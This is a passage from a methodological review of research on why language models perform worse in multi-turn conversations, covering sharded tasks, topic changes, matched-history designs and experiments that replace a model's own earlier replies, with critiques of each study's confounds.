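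Both models did worse once the task was split into two pieces, with a small loss of aptitude and a large rise in unreliability. Splitting it further made no major difference. An eight-piece conversation can have four times as many turns as a two-piece one, and it usually contains more of the model's own text because the 1,000-token limit applied to each reply, not to the whole conversation. If each additional turn or reply lowered performance by a similar amount, the eight-piece scores should have been clearly lower.

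There are two very different ways in which turns could affect a score. Here are invented scores for a model that gets 90 on a fresh request:

| Turns | Loses 3 points with each added turn | Loses 21 points once, at the second turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 87 | 69 |
| 4 | 81 | 69 |
| 8 | 69 | 69 |
| 20 | 33 | 69 |

An experiment that tested only one turn and eight turns would find the same 21-point drop whether scores fell steadily with each added turn or fell all at once at the second turn. It would be wrong to divide the drop by seven and report a loss of 3 points per turn unless the scores in between fell steadily. Cutting an eight-turn chat to four turns would recover 12 of the 21 points if the drop is steady, but none if it all happens at the second turn. In that case, only putting the request into one message helps.

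A step also suggests a cause that occurs once. In the sharded conversations, the second turn is the first to follow an answer to an incomplete request. Splitting the same task into eight pieces adds more incomplete requests, but the model makes its first guess either way. The step therefore fits late disclosure better than a general effect of adding turns. Performance did not drop in Laban and Hayashi's five-turn translation test, where later pieces rarely changed the earlier answers.

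As in the main experiment, part of the rise in unreliability comes from the setup, because only the multi-turn runs differ in their earlier messages. The test is also too small to rule out a small drop in performance with each turn. A drop of one point per turn would total only six points between two turns and eight, which could easily go undetected in an average over 31 instructions.

*TutorCaseBench* (2026) compares dialogues of different lengths without late disclosure. Eleven models read a dialogue between a tutor and a student who refuses a task, gets upset or stops paying attention, then write the tutor's next response or a longer-term plan. A response succeeds if it meets at least one criterion taken from published case studies of such students. For 130 student profiles, a quarter of the total, the researchers generated new dialogues of four and eight messages to compare with the original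 six-message dialogues. Success rates were 45.8% at four messages, 46.6% at six and 46.8% at eight.

The researchers did not hold length fixed, because they told the model that wrote the dialogues how many messages to write but set no word limit. The longer dialogues therefore probably contained more text as well. This makes the flat result a little more informative, since neither the extra messages nor the extra text seems to have lowered the scores. But the dialogues ranged only from two exchanges to four, so a single drop at the second turn would lower all three scores equally, and the comparison would not show it. The tested models also saw each dialogue as text within one prompt, and Gemini had written both sides, so the test does not cover the effects of role markers or of a model's own replies.

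Over longer conversations, scores can keep falling well after the second turn. In Şenol's 100-turn conversations about budgets and stock, accuracy took around twenty turns to fall to about 0.1. Harder questions don't explain the fall, because even in conversations whose questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was only 0.10 to 0.14, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 when a program replaced the history with the current numbers. This looks much more like a gradual decline than a single drop. But each turn also adds tokens, another of the model's own answers and another change to the numbers it has to track, and any of these could produce the same decline.

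## Changing the topic of the earlier conversation

A model can lose most of its accuracy without any change of subject, as it did in Şenol's 100-turn conversations, which each kept to one task. That result doesn't show whether changing the subject does harm of its own. Such change is usually called "topic drift", a term that covers both the number of topic switches (points where the subject or task changes) and the topical distance between the history and the current request.

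Suppose a user asks about a bug in a Python program after eight earlier turns:

| Earlier turns | Switches, counting the one before the request | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Eight about the same program | 0 | Small |
| Eight about a wedding speech | 1 | Large |
| Two each about SQL, JavaScript, C and Rust | 4 | Fairly small |
| Two each about a recipe, a lease, a poem and a sore knee | 4 | Large |

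An experiment that compares only the first and last rows changes both quantities, so it can't show which one matters.

### Measuring topical distance

The simplest measure is a task label. The experimenter draws requests from several datasets and treats two requests as close if they come from the same one. Labels are easy to reproduce, but datasets differ in more than subject. Going from film reviews to algebra problems also changes the wording of the prompt and the form of the answer, from "positive" or "negative" to a letter. *Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) therefore labels each dataset by whether it includes images, whether it needs reasoning, and what form the answer takes.

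Embeddings give a continuous measure. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance is

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

which is 0 when two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used it to measure how far conversations move from their first message. Early on, the mean distance was 0.690 in Reddit discussions and 0.283 in conversations among language models. The amount of text can affect an embedding, so the researchers also ran the comparison with an adjustment for message length. The same problem arises when an experimenter compares a one-line request with a history of several thousand tokens. Shared vocabulary can also make two texts look closer than they are, as with a bread recipe and a biology question about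 yeast.

People or models can also rate distance directly. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots to rank tasks by similarity to a reference task, and three gave identical rankings. However, a ranking gives only the order. Raters who aren't told whether to judge the subject or the type of task may also mix the two.

None of these measures shows whether the tested model detects a switch. Sinha and colleagues joined the openings of unrelated conversations and asked ten models, at each user message, whether the topic had changed and which earlier turns were still relevant. At a switch, no earlier turn is relevant. In conversations built from factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B listed at least one earlier turn at 88% of the switches, and GPT-4o at 0.2%. In casual chats, GPT-4o-mini was the best of the ten at detecting switches without a cue phrase, yet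 it listed an earlier turn at every one of them. Most models were worse at detecting later switches, but later switches also follow more turns and more tokens. Sinha and colleagues did not test whether turns from before a switch made the models' answers worse.

### An early task-switch experiment

Gupta and colleagues measured the quality of answers on five datasets: news summaries, sentiment of film reviews, questions about tweets, and multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra and on human aging. The history had up to six turns from one dataset, and the final request came from another. They tested 15 such switches on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and compared each score with the model's score on the same requests without history.

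In the main experiment, the earlier replies are the datasets' reference answers, so no mistake in the history can spread to the final answer. Each conversation also has only one switch. But the baseline has no history, so a switch always comes with extra turns and tokens.

With algebra as the final task, accuracy changed by these percentages of the no-history score:

| Six earlier turns | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
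|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (no switch) | +16.2 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +32.9 |
| News summaries | −10.4 | −7.6 | −19.3 | −22.6 |
| Film reviews | +1.8 | −9.2 | −13.1 | +12.2 |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1 | −7.6 | −12.3 | −8.5 |

These large percentage losses come from an algebra test with only 99 questions. Without a history, Mistral got 21 right, fewer than expected from guessing. Its 22.6% loss and GPT-4's 9.2% loss each amount to about five questions. When the final task was to classify about 1,070 film reviews, no switch lowered accuracy by more than 5.3%.

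Gupta and colleagues' full results, which cover all 15 switches, don't support their description of improvements after a switch as rare and marginal. Performance improved in 29 of the 58 combinations of model and switch with a published score, worsened in 27 and stayed the same in 2. GPT-4 did 25.6% better on tweets after film reviews. Some of this variation is noise, since the change for GPT-3.5 on algebra after tweets is −14.1% in one of the paper's tables and +6.5% in another.

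The paper also proposes a measure that needs no correct answers. The researchers take the model's most likely reply to the request alone, then check how probable that same reply is once the history is there:

sensitivity = average of ln(probability without history / probability with history)

Sensitivity is on the same scale as the loss in the padding experiments, so 0.69 again means a halved probability. Gupta and colleagues suggest using it to predict which topic switches will hurt a deployed model. But Llama's highest sensitivity on algebra, 31.5, came after a history of algebra, when the topic had not changed and accuracy barely moved. The measure seems to respond to any change in the wording of the model's reply. It also grows with the length of the reply, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token in a 100-token reply becomes 10%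 less likely, the sensitivity is about 10.5, even if the final answer is the same.

The difference between the earlier task and algebra explained little of the change in accuracy. The chatbots ranked film reviews as the task least like algebra, yet film reviews raised Mistral's algebra accuracy by 10.9% on average over three-turn and six-turn histories, while news summaries, which they ranked as closer, lowered it by 15.9%. There were only three other tasks to rank, so even a strong correlation would not have been very convincing.

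Gupta and colleagues used random conversations as a control to test whether the change of task matters or whether any unrelated history would have the same effect. The random histories had no effect on film reviews, but they changed accuracy on algebra, where Llama's accuracy fell the most. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the change of task is the main cause of the losses, but most of the large losses occurred on algebra, where an unrelated history without any consistent task also reduced accuracy.

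### Histories of equal length

A fairer comparison gives the model a history in both conditions. Kawarada and colleagues did this with six datasets, three of which include images. They put one, three or five solved examples before the final request, either from the same dataset or from a different one, and defined

switch cost = 100 × (score after a different task − score after the same task) / score after the same task

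Both histories now have the same number of turns, but the model also learns how to do the task from the same-task history. In Gupta and colleagues' results, Mistral's algebra score was 12.2% above its no-history level after film reviews and 32.9% above it after algebra. The film reviews improved the score, but the switch cost is still 100 × (1.122 − 1.329) / 1.329, or about −16%, because the algebra history improved it more.

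This probably explains much of Kawarada and colleagues' most striking result. After five text-only examples, scores on image tasks were 19% to 43% lower than after examples of the same image task. When image examples came before text tasks, scores fell by less than 8%. Many of the image questions require a one- or two-word answer. On one of the image datasets, GPT-4.1-mini's answers averaged 1.69 words after same-task examples and 3.69 words after multiple-choice questions. In one case it wrote "Yes, the leaves are large" where the expected answer was "yes". Automatic scoring can mark the longer answer wrong, although a user would hardly mind the extra words.

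Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, came closer to changing only the subject. They tested six models on 198 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The histories consisted of easier multiple-choice questions with their correct answers, either from science and mathematics or from fields such as history, law and philosophy, and ran to 4,000, 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The task and the form of the answer stayed the same. Instructions on how to answer came either only at the top of the conversation or again just before the final question. At 64,000 tokens, the accuracies were:

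| Model | No history | Science, instructions at top | Other fields, instructions at top | Science, instructions repeated | Other fields, instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 36.5% | 34.7% | 31.5% | 35.9% | 34.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2% | 38.0% | 19.0% | 37.5% | 36.2% |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 34.0% | 12.8% | 47.5% | 43.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 47.3% | 46.0% | 55.2% | 53.4% |
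| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 44.1% | 35.5% | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1% | 29.3% | 20.5% | 40.4% | 41.6% |
| Average | 46.2% | 37.9% | 27.6% | 44.1% | 43.4% |

When the instructions appeared only at the top, changing the topic of the earlier conversation lowered scores by about 10 points on average. Repeating the instructions reduced the drop to less than 1 point, and both GPT models then did slightly better after the unrelated questions. The effect of changing the topic therefore depends almost entirely on where the instructions are.

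Three scores in the "other fields" column are below the 25% expected from guessing. Hankache and colleagues read the replies and found that formatting was the main cause. Models often picked the right option but wrote it in a form that the scoring program could not read, such as LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. The paper's headline result, a relative drop of 73% for Gemini Flash, is therefore mostly a drop in usable answers. That drop matters to a developer whose software has to read the reply, but it is weak evidence that the model got worse at physics.

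Hankache and colleagues also used histories made of real chats between people and other models, with the instructions next to the final question. At 64,000 tokens the six models averaged 41.5%, which is 4.7 points below their score with no history. Most of that loss had already appeared at 4,000 tokens. The chats change topic often and are unlike the final question in subject, but the models lost only a little over half as much as they did after orderly science questions with the instructions at the top.

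### Mixed-topic conversations

Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, set out to test chats in which the user keeps changing the subject. The study has three tasks, each in a single-message version and a multi-turn version, with nine models and 900 pairs per task:

| Task | Single message | Multi-turn | What else the multi-turn version changes |
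|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an answer to five sentences | .764 | .396 | The instruction is several turns back |
| Choose the right tool for a request | .999 | .763 | Other requests come first, without replies |
| Extract the details of a restaurant booking | .981 | .924 | The details are scattered, and may change |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance, but none isolates the effect of topic. Every multi-turn version adds turns and tokens. The first also separates the instruction from the question, and the third spreads the facts over several messages, as in a sharded conversation. GPT-5 wrote the two versions in each pair from separate prompts, so their final questions may differ.

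The task with the largest drop may have had little topic change. Myung describes the five-sentence conversations as moving through unrelated topics, but GPT-5 was prompted to generate a natural conversation about one topic after the first message. If it did so, the drop from .764 to .396 mainly shows what happens to an old instruction in a chat that stays on one subject.

(The pooled figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's results for each model. Averaging the nine models gives .801 and .392 for the five-sentence task, and .981 and .861 for bookings, so the loss on bookings could be 6 points or 12.)

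Myung also breaks down accuracy by the length of the conversation:

| Turns | Five-sentence limit | Tool choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | .40 | – |
| 6 | .28 | .76 |
| 7 | .38 | .74 |
| 8 | .15 | .82 |
| 9 | .29 | .74 |
| 10 | – | .96 |
| 11 | .25 | .78 |
| 12 | – | .80 |
| 13 | – | .75 |
| 14 | – | .81 |
| 15 | – | .75 |

A turn is a single message in the first task and a user message in the second. Myung cites a peak accuracy of 96% at ten turns on the five-sentence limit as evidence that length is not the dominant factor, but that figure is for tool choice. The five-sentence results have no ten-turn row. They start at their highest value, .40, and end at .25 with a lot of scatter in between, so a decline with length remains possible. They can average .396 only if nearly every conversation had five turns, so the breakdown probably covers only some of the data.

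For tool choice, accuracy is flat from 6 to 15 turns, apart from the odd peak at ten. It falls as the conversation involves more tools, from 98% with two to 82% with three, 74% with four and 64% with five, though it is 71% with six. Each tool stands for a subject, such as weather, stocks or recipes, so this is the study's best evidence that the variety of subjects matters more than the number of turns.

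However, the tool conversations contain only user messages. In one example, the user asks for Apple's share price and then for the weather in Paris, and the model picks the stock tool. In a normal chat, the model would have answered the first question before the user asked the second. Without that answer, the model may be working through the requests in order. More subjects also mean more unanswered requests to choose from, so the drop from 98% to 64% can't be attributed to the change of subject itself.

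### Why unrelated text can do more harm than similar text

The results with instructions at the top seem to contradict the padding experiments, in which neutral filler often did little damage and competing text did a lot. Those experiments suggest that a model should answer a physics question better after a philosophy quiz than after a physics quiz.

In a retrieval test, the answer is somewhere in the input, and the model can mistake similar text for it. In Hankache and colleagues' test, the question is self-contained, and the model needs nothing from an earlier quiz on another topic except the instructions at the top. So the history can't easily supply a wrong fact, but it can make the model answer in the wrong form. An earlier topic could affect a later answer in at least three ways, and these imply different effects of distance.

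The model might carry over the format of its earlier replies. That would hurt when the new task needs a different format, and it does happen that behavior persists. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied whether a model that has just refused a request, given a false answer or agreed with a user's claim is likely to do the same again. They ordered questions so that neighbors were similar, using embeddings, or shuffled them, and had the models answer 20-turn conversations. Their measure adds two probabilities:

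trace = P(behavior now, if it was there last turn) + P(no behavior now, if it was absent last turn)

The trace is 1 when one turn has no influence on the next. It averaged 1.31 when neighboring questions were similar and 1.06 when the questions were shuffled, so changing the subject seems to weaken the carryover from earlier turns. But part of the difference arises because a model is likely to treat similar questions the same way even in separate chats. If it refuses one question about making explosives, it will probably refuse the next. Simhi and colleagues also ran a test with Llama 3.1 8B that kept the question fixed and varied what the model had done just before. The trace in that test averaged about 1.10, so some carryover remains, but much less than 1.31 suggests.

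Copying the format of earlier answers doesn't explain the largest format failures either. In Hankache and colleagues' histories, every earlier answer was in the correct format, so a model that copied them would have scored better. Copying also doesn't explain GPT-4.1-mini's wordy answers about images, because the earlier replies were reference answers to multiple-choice questions, which are usually short. The model more likely answered in its usual way because nothing in the conversation showed it that one word was enough.

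Forgotten standing instructions are a better explanation. If an early instruction loses influence, repeating it should restore the score, as Hankache and colleagues found. The decline should also occur in chats that stay on one subject, and Myung's five-sentence task looks like an example. *DIAL* (2026), a study of how to make models keep to a requested concept, compares giving an instruction only in the first turn with restating it in every turn. When the instruction was given only once, one of the study's fine-tuned models stopped keeping to the concept as early as the second turn.

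But forgetting alone would not explain why the model does worse after philosophy than after physics, because the instructions were equally far back in both cases. The model may instead apply them only to the earlier quiz, since a change from philosophy to physics is some evidence that a new task has begun. An experimenter could test this by stating at the top that the format applies to every question in the conversation, whatever its subject. If this closes the gap without a reminder at the end, the model had applied the instructions too narrowly rather than forgotten them.

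If rival facts cause the errors, topic distance should have the opposite effect, because a history on the same subject contains more facts that could be mistaken for the answer. A model could confuse the user's dinner reservation with a friend's, but not with small talk about the weather. Myung's booking results don't show this effect. Accuracy was 91% in conversations that mention other people's bookings, 86% in those with small talk and 85% in those where the user changes their mind. The comparison is weak, though, because many of the conversations combine these features. The answer key may also contain errors. In Myung's example of a confused booking, the user asks for 7 pm and mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm. The model answers 7 pm, but the key lists 6 pm.

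The padding experiments are much stronger evidence for interference from rival facts than for the other mechanism. If both mechanisms are real, the direction of the effect of topical distance depends on the request. A history on a distant topic does more harm when the request depends on an old instruction, while a history on a close topic does more harm when the request depends on a particular fact in that history. An average over both kinds of request could be near zero even if each effect is large.

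### The history-swap test

No experiment described so far changes only the subject of the conversation history. Hankache and colleagues matched the number of tokens and used the same answers for every model, but they did not match the number of turns. Law questions are often long, so the unrelated histories may have had fewer turns. The final questions were also all about science, so the results could also mean that histories from other fields are worse to have before any question, including one on the same topic.

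A swap solves the second problem. Take one finished chat about taxes and one about gardening, then write one new request on each subject. Put each request after each history, which gives four inputs. Here are invented scores:

| | Tax request | Gardening request |
|---|---|---|
| After the tax chat | 84 | 70 |
| After the gardening chat | 74 | 68 |

Someone who tested only the tax request would find that an unrelated history costs 10 points. With the gardening request, the unrelated history comes out 2 points *ahead*. The effect of distance is the average of the two differences:

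[(84 − 74) + (68 − 70)] / 2 = 4

Each chat serves once as the related history and once as the unrelated one, and each request follows both chats. Suppose the gardening chat lowers every score by 6 points, perhaps because it contains a confusing list. That makes the first difference 6 points too large and the second 6 points too small, so the two errors cancel. The difficulty of the requests also cancels. One pair of chats would prove very little, so a real test needs many pairs.

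The two chats should have the same number of turns and nearly the same number of user tokens and reply tokens. The tested model should have written the replies in both, under the same settings. Searching a large pool for matching chats is better than cutting replies to length, because cutting changes the model's own text. The replies should also have a similar format, such as short paragraphs, or the test will measure the effect of format as well as topic.

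The final requests must be self-contained, as a good share of later messages in real chats are, and their wording must be identical after the related and unrelated histories. The related history must also not give away the answer. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories about a user, placed the same test queries after either a conversation that leads up to them or an unrelated one. It reworded the final query only in the first condition, to make the conversation sound natural, so the two conditions differ in wording as well as topic.

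A positive result could mean that an unrelated history hurts performance or that a related one helps, for instance by supplying useful terms. Running the same requests without a history gives some indication of which is true, although that baseline also removes the turns and tokens. Running every test with the format instructions at the top, and again with them next to the request, would show whether the interaction in Hankache and colleagues' results remains when the histories match.

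Measuring the effect of the number of switches requires a different test. A conversation could have four turns about taxes (T) and four about gardening (G), followed by a request about a third subject. The order TTTTGGGG has two switches, counting the one before the request, and TGTGTGTG has eight. The text and its average distance from the request are the same in both. The replies have to come from separate fresh chats so that they make sense in either order. Both versions should also end with the same gardening turn, because Simhi and colleagues found that the most recent turn has the strongest influence on the next reply.

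## Replacing the model's own earlier replies

Two chats matched on length, turns and format both still contain the model's own earlier replies. An experimenter can test whether those replies make the last answer worse by taking a recorded conversation, keeping every user message, changing the model's earlier replies and asking for the last answer again.

Suppose a user plans a city trip over six turns. In turn 2 the model wrongly states that a museum is closed on Wednesdays, and in turn 6 it leaves the museum out of Wednesday's schedule. If the experimenter corrects the turn-2 reply and the model then includes the museum, the earlier mistake probably caused the omission.

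### What to put in the model's slot

Deleting the replies would leave several user messages in a row, which is an unusual input for a chat model. Experimenters therefore put something else where the reply was:

| Replacement | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder, such as "Acknowledged" | User messages, number of turns | The history gets shorter, and the model appears to have answered nothing |
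| Filler of equal length | User messages, turns, roughly the tokens | Unrelated or repetitive text appears as the model's own |
| One-sentence summary | User messages, turns, the gist of each reply | The history gets shorter, and mistakes may drop out or survive |
| Another model's reply | User messages, turns, subject | Quality, style and length may all differ |
| Reply with a planted error | User messages, turns, nearly all the text | The error may be unlike those the model makes itself |

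The experimenter must also choose whether to regenerate only the last answer, which tests the direct effect of the edited text, or every reply after the edit, which includes knock-on effects, since a better turn 2 may lead to a better turn 3. In both cases the user's later messages still respond to the original replies, which limits all replays of this kind.

### Real chats without the replies

Huang and colleagues tried several of these replacements on 350 logged chats of five to ten turns, 200 from WildChat and 150 from ShareLM, a similar collection. Four models answered every user message after the first: Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. Each model answered once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 picked the better answer in each pair, once for quality and once for staying on topic. One of the researchers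 checked 80 judgments by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74 of them.

The table counts the models that did about as well with the reduced history as with the full one:

| Reduced history | Staying on topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| User messages, with one-sentence summaries of the replies | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| User messages, with placeholders for the replies | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
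| Nothing before the current message | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as well" here means that the confidence intervals of the two win rates are no more than 10 points apart, so the win rates themselves can differ by more than that. Still, the summaries did clearly better than the placeholders. Models seem to need the gist of the earlier replies, but not their full text. Summaries also made the new answers about 25% shorter, because the models repeated less of what they had already covered.

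GPT-4 and other commercial models, rather than the tested models, wrote the replies in this comparison during the original chats. The comparison therefore shows what happens when a model reads another model's replies as its own earlier turns. It is weaker evidence about whether a model's own replies harm it.

The researchers therefore ran a second version in which each model's own replies went back into the history. Placeholders now led to better answers than the full history for the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B, although they did slightly worse for DeepSeek when the judge saw only the final answers without the reasoning. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, the smallest and the strongest of the four models, still gave better answers with the full history, so there is no simple rule that weak models do worse with their own replies in the history.

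The second version also has a flaw that makes the models' own replies look less useful than they would be in a live chat. In one logged chat, a user asks for references and then complains that the second one doesn't work, meaning the second one the original model gave. If the tested model listed a different reference second, its own reply is a poor guide to what the user means.

The placeholder condition also has a confound. It includes an instruction that the placeholders stand for finished turns and that the model should focus only on the newest message, while the full-history condition has no such instruction. Some of the benefit of placeholders could therefore come from the instruction. Running the full history with the same instruction would show how much.

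### Sharded math problems

Huang and colleagues used the 103 sharded math problems from Laban and Hayashi's study, so they could check answers against a key instead of relying on a judge. They found that replacing the model's earlier replies with placeholders recovered part of the accuracy lost in the sharded version.

In one problem, GPT-5.2 has to work out how much tea there was before a party. The user has said that 10 quarts are left over and that four students drank 1.5 quarts each, so the model answers 16 quarts, or 4 gallons. The next message adds that 16 students drank 2 quarts each. The model calculates 32 + 10 = 42 quarts and leaves out the first four students. With placeholders in place of its earlier replies, it counts both groups and gets the correct 48 quarts. The earlier reply was correct given what the user had revealed by then. It seems to have caused the later error by making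 the problem look finished, so that the model treated the new fact as a correction.

In another example, about planks cut from an 80-foot tree, Qwen3-4B knows only the height, so it assumes that the trunk is a cylinder 10 inches wide and works with volumes from then on. It answers \$97.80 instead of \$96. Most of the error comes from a slip in arithmetic: the model writes the trunk's volume as 44.2 cubic feet instead of 43.6, and each later reply builds on that number. The researchers blame the made-up width, but it can't be the reason, because the model later divides one volume by another and the width cancels out. This is still harm from an earlier reply, but the usual advice not to make assumptions would not have prevented it.

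### Mistakes that carry over

Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors and habits that spread from one reply to later ones. Qwen3, for example, wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* as novels with child narrators. When the user then supplied an essay that mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract, the model included both books in the abstract.

To measure how common this is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 GPT-5.2 answers from 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 answers (14.3%) across 59 conversations. Of these, 39 kept following an earlier reply even though the user now wanted something else, 30 reused faulty or unsuitable code, and 27 repeated a false claim.

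A long history might cause such mistakes regardless of its content. To test this, the researchers replaced all the replies before each of the 96 answers in those three groups with filler of the same length. They used random Python code for the code cases and random Wikipedia passages for the rest. GPT-5.2 answered again, and the same judge flagged none of the 96 new answers.

The drop from 96 to 0 is less decisive than it looks, because the test could hardly have come out any other way. The judge decided whether an earlier reply had harmed the new answer. When the earlier replies are encyclopedia passages on unrelated subjects, they contain no false claim about the user's novel for the model to repeat. The new answer could be vague, incomplete or wrong in a new way and still count as unpolluted. The code cases are a somewhat better test, since a piece of the random Python could have turned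 up in the answer, and apparently none did.

Selection adds to the problem because the researchers edited only conversations that had already gone wrong, and GPT-5.2 doesn't write the same answer every time. If it repeated only half of the 96 mistakes on a second attempt, 48 would have disappeared without any edit. Most of the judge's false alarms would disappear too. The researchers would have had to regenerate the same 96 answers with the original history to find out how many mistakes disappeared without an edit.

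The filler also affected the model's behavior. In one answer, GPT-5.2 apologized for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text", so it evidently treated the filler as its own writing.

The examples leave little doubt that mistakes carry over. The filler test can't show whether a conversation is better off without the replies, because it never scored the new answers for quality. In the version with its own replies, GPT-5.2 gave better answers with the full history than with placeholders, even though the judge found pollution in one answer out of seven, so its earlier replies apparently helped more often than they hurt.

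### Sharded conversations with empty replies

Li and colleagues made similar edits on a larger scale, using Laban and Hayashi's six main tasks, with answers that a program can score. They recorded sharded conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Then they replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the last reply again. This edit, neutralization, keeps the turns but removes the content of the model's earlier replies.

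Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Behind that small gain are much larger effects in both directions:

| Group | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models and tasks | +.027 | +.013 to +.041 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −.149 | −.186 to −.111 |
| Tool calls ("Actions") | +.223 | +.181 to +.265 |
| Python functions ("Code") | −.133 | −.180 to −.087 |
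| Database queries | +.036 | −.007 to +.080 |

The average gives every model and every task equal weight. Leaving out DeepSeek would make the gain about .071, while leaving out tool calls would turn it into a loss of about .012. A benchmark with slightly different tasks could therefore have led to the opposite conclusion about whether a model's own replies are harmful.

Early guessing doesn't explain the pattern well. In Laban and Hayashi's study, models guessed early on both tool calls and database queries. If these guesses were the main problem, removing them should have helped with both tasks, but the gain on database queries was small and could be zero. On Python functions, the earlier drafts were probably worth keeping, since a program that handles four of five requirements is a useful start.

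DeepSeek's loss may have more to do with the placeholder than with the replies it replaced. By the end, every earlier reply in the conversation is "Acknowledged", and the last message contains just one more fact. Another "Acknowledged" would be a natural continuation, but it would score zero. Counting such replies would be an easy way to check this.

Neutralization also shortens the history, so the gain could come from length. Li and colleagues therefore tested a version that repeated "Acknowledged" until each placeholder had as many words as the original reply. The added length made almost no difference. On 264 conversations with valid results for all versions, the short placeholder raised scores by .069 and the long one by .068.

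This is better evidence against length as the cause than the filler test, because the researchers scored the answers themselves and did not choose only failures. But the interval for the difference between the two placeholders runs from −.039 to +.035, so shortening could still account for more than half of the .069. The lengths were also matched in words rather than tokens, and a page of one repeated word is unusual input. Because the original conversations are short, even a perfect result would be weak evidence about a chat with 100,000 tokens of earlier replies.

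### How much of the gap is due to the replies

The drop from the full instruction to the sharded conversation averaged .186 across the five models. Neutralization recovered .027 of this, or about 15%. With DeepSeek excluded, it recovered about 40% of the average drop.

Neither figure measures the share of the damage that the replies cause, because neutralization removes useful replies along with misleading ones. The .027 is what remains after the losses cancel most of the gains. Among the 1,924 conversations with right or wrong answers, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures, so a method that removed only the harmful replies would recover more.

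The other 85% also mixes several possible causes. After neutralization, the user's messages still contain the task in reworded pieces, the final message still holds only the last piece, and the conversation still has several turns. The placeholders may also do some harm. To separate these causes, one could add a neutralized conversation whose last message repeats the whole task. If its score came close to that of a fresh request, scattered facts would explain most of the 85%. If it stayed low, the turns or the placeholders would be the more likely cause.

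### Editing one reply at a time

Removing all the replies can't show which of them mattered. Li and colleagues therefore took 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction. For each reply before the last, they replaced only that reply with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's remaining messages and had the model generate its later replies again. This produced 1,440 valid results, about six per conversation.

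At least one of these edits raised the final score in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%). On the tasks with right or wrong answers, at least one edit turned failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations (48.4%). Replies close to the final request were about as harmful as distant ones, which weakens the case for the common practice of dropping the oldest replies first.

However, these conversations had all gone badly to begin with. On a task with right or wrong answers, every one of them started with a score of 0, so a new run could only match it or beat it. Each conversation also got about six chances. If an unedited rerun succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is

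P(at least one success in six runs) = 1 − (1 − p)⁶

At p = 0.10 this is 47%, close to the 48.4% that the edits achieved. So if one failed conversation in ten comes out right when the model tries again, retrying alone could explain almost all of the headline figure, even if none of the model's earlier replies were harmful.

Reruns sometimes gave different results, even though the models ran at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to make them pick the most likely word every time. The researchers took 60 conversations, picked the edit with the largest effect in each, and ran it twice more. Only 43 of the 60 edits had the same kind of effect (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs. A one-in-ten success rate for unedited reruns is therefore quite plausible.

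The missing control is an unedited rerun. The experimenter would replay the same failed conversations from the same points, with the original reply still in place, and as many times as in the edited version. The effect of an edit is then

effect of the edit = success rate after the edit − success rate after an unedited rerun

Li and colleagues report reruns of chosen edits but no reruns of the unedited conversations. To be comparable, the unedited reruns would also have to regenerate every later reply, as the edited runs do.

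When the researchers gave each conversation equal weight, 31.5% of the edits raised the score, well above one in ten. Some of these gains come from the table captions and summaries, where almost any change of wording moves the score a little, but ignoring changes of up to .01 barely altered the number of conversations that gained. So chance alone could explain the results only if reruns raised the score fairly often. On the other hand, if the gains had fallen at random, a rate of 31.5% over six edits would have helped about 90% of the conversations, but only 63.7% improved. Some conversations improved after several different edits while others never did, as we'd expect if the first group were close calls that any disturbance could tip.

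The reported rate of harm, 10.8% of edits, is too low for a similar reason. A score of 0 can't fall, so all the harmful edits must come from the 80 conversations with captions and summaries, where about a third of the edits lowered the score. Many of the earlier replies were therefore useful, even in conversations chosen because they went wrong.

### Good replies and planted errors

The experimenter can avoid much of this uncertainty by controlling the quality of the earlier replies. For 100 of their finance questions, Chen and colleagues replaced all of Qwen2.5-7B's earlier replies with correct answers they had written using search engines. The model then answered the last question better than it did with its own replies or with no history. This shows that a history of turns and replies isn't harmful in itself. But the new replies also contained researched facts that the model could reuse,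 so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing mistakes.

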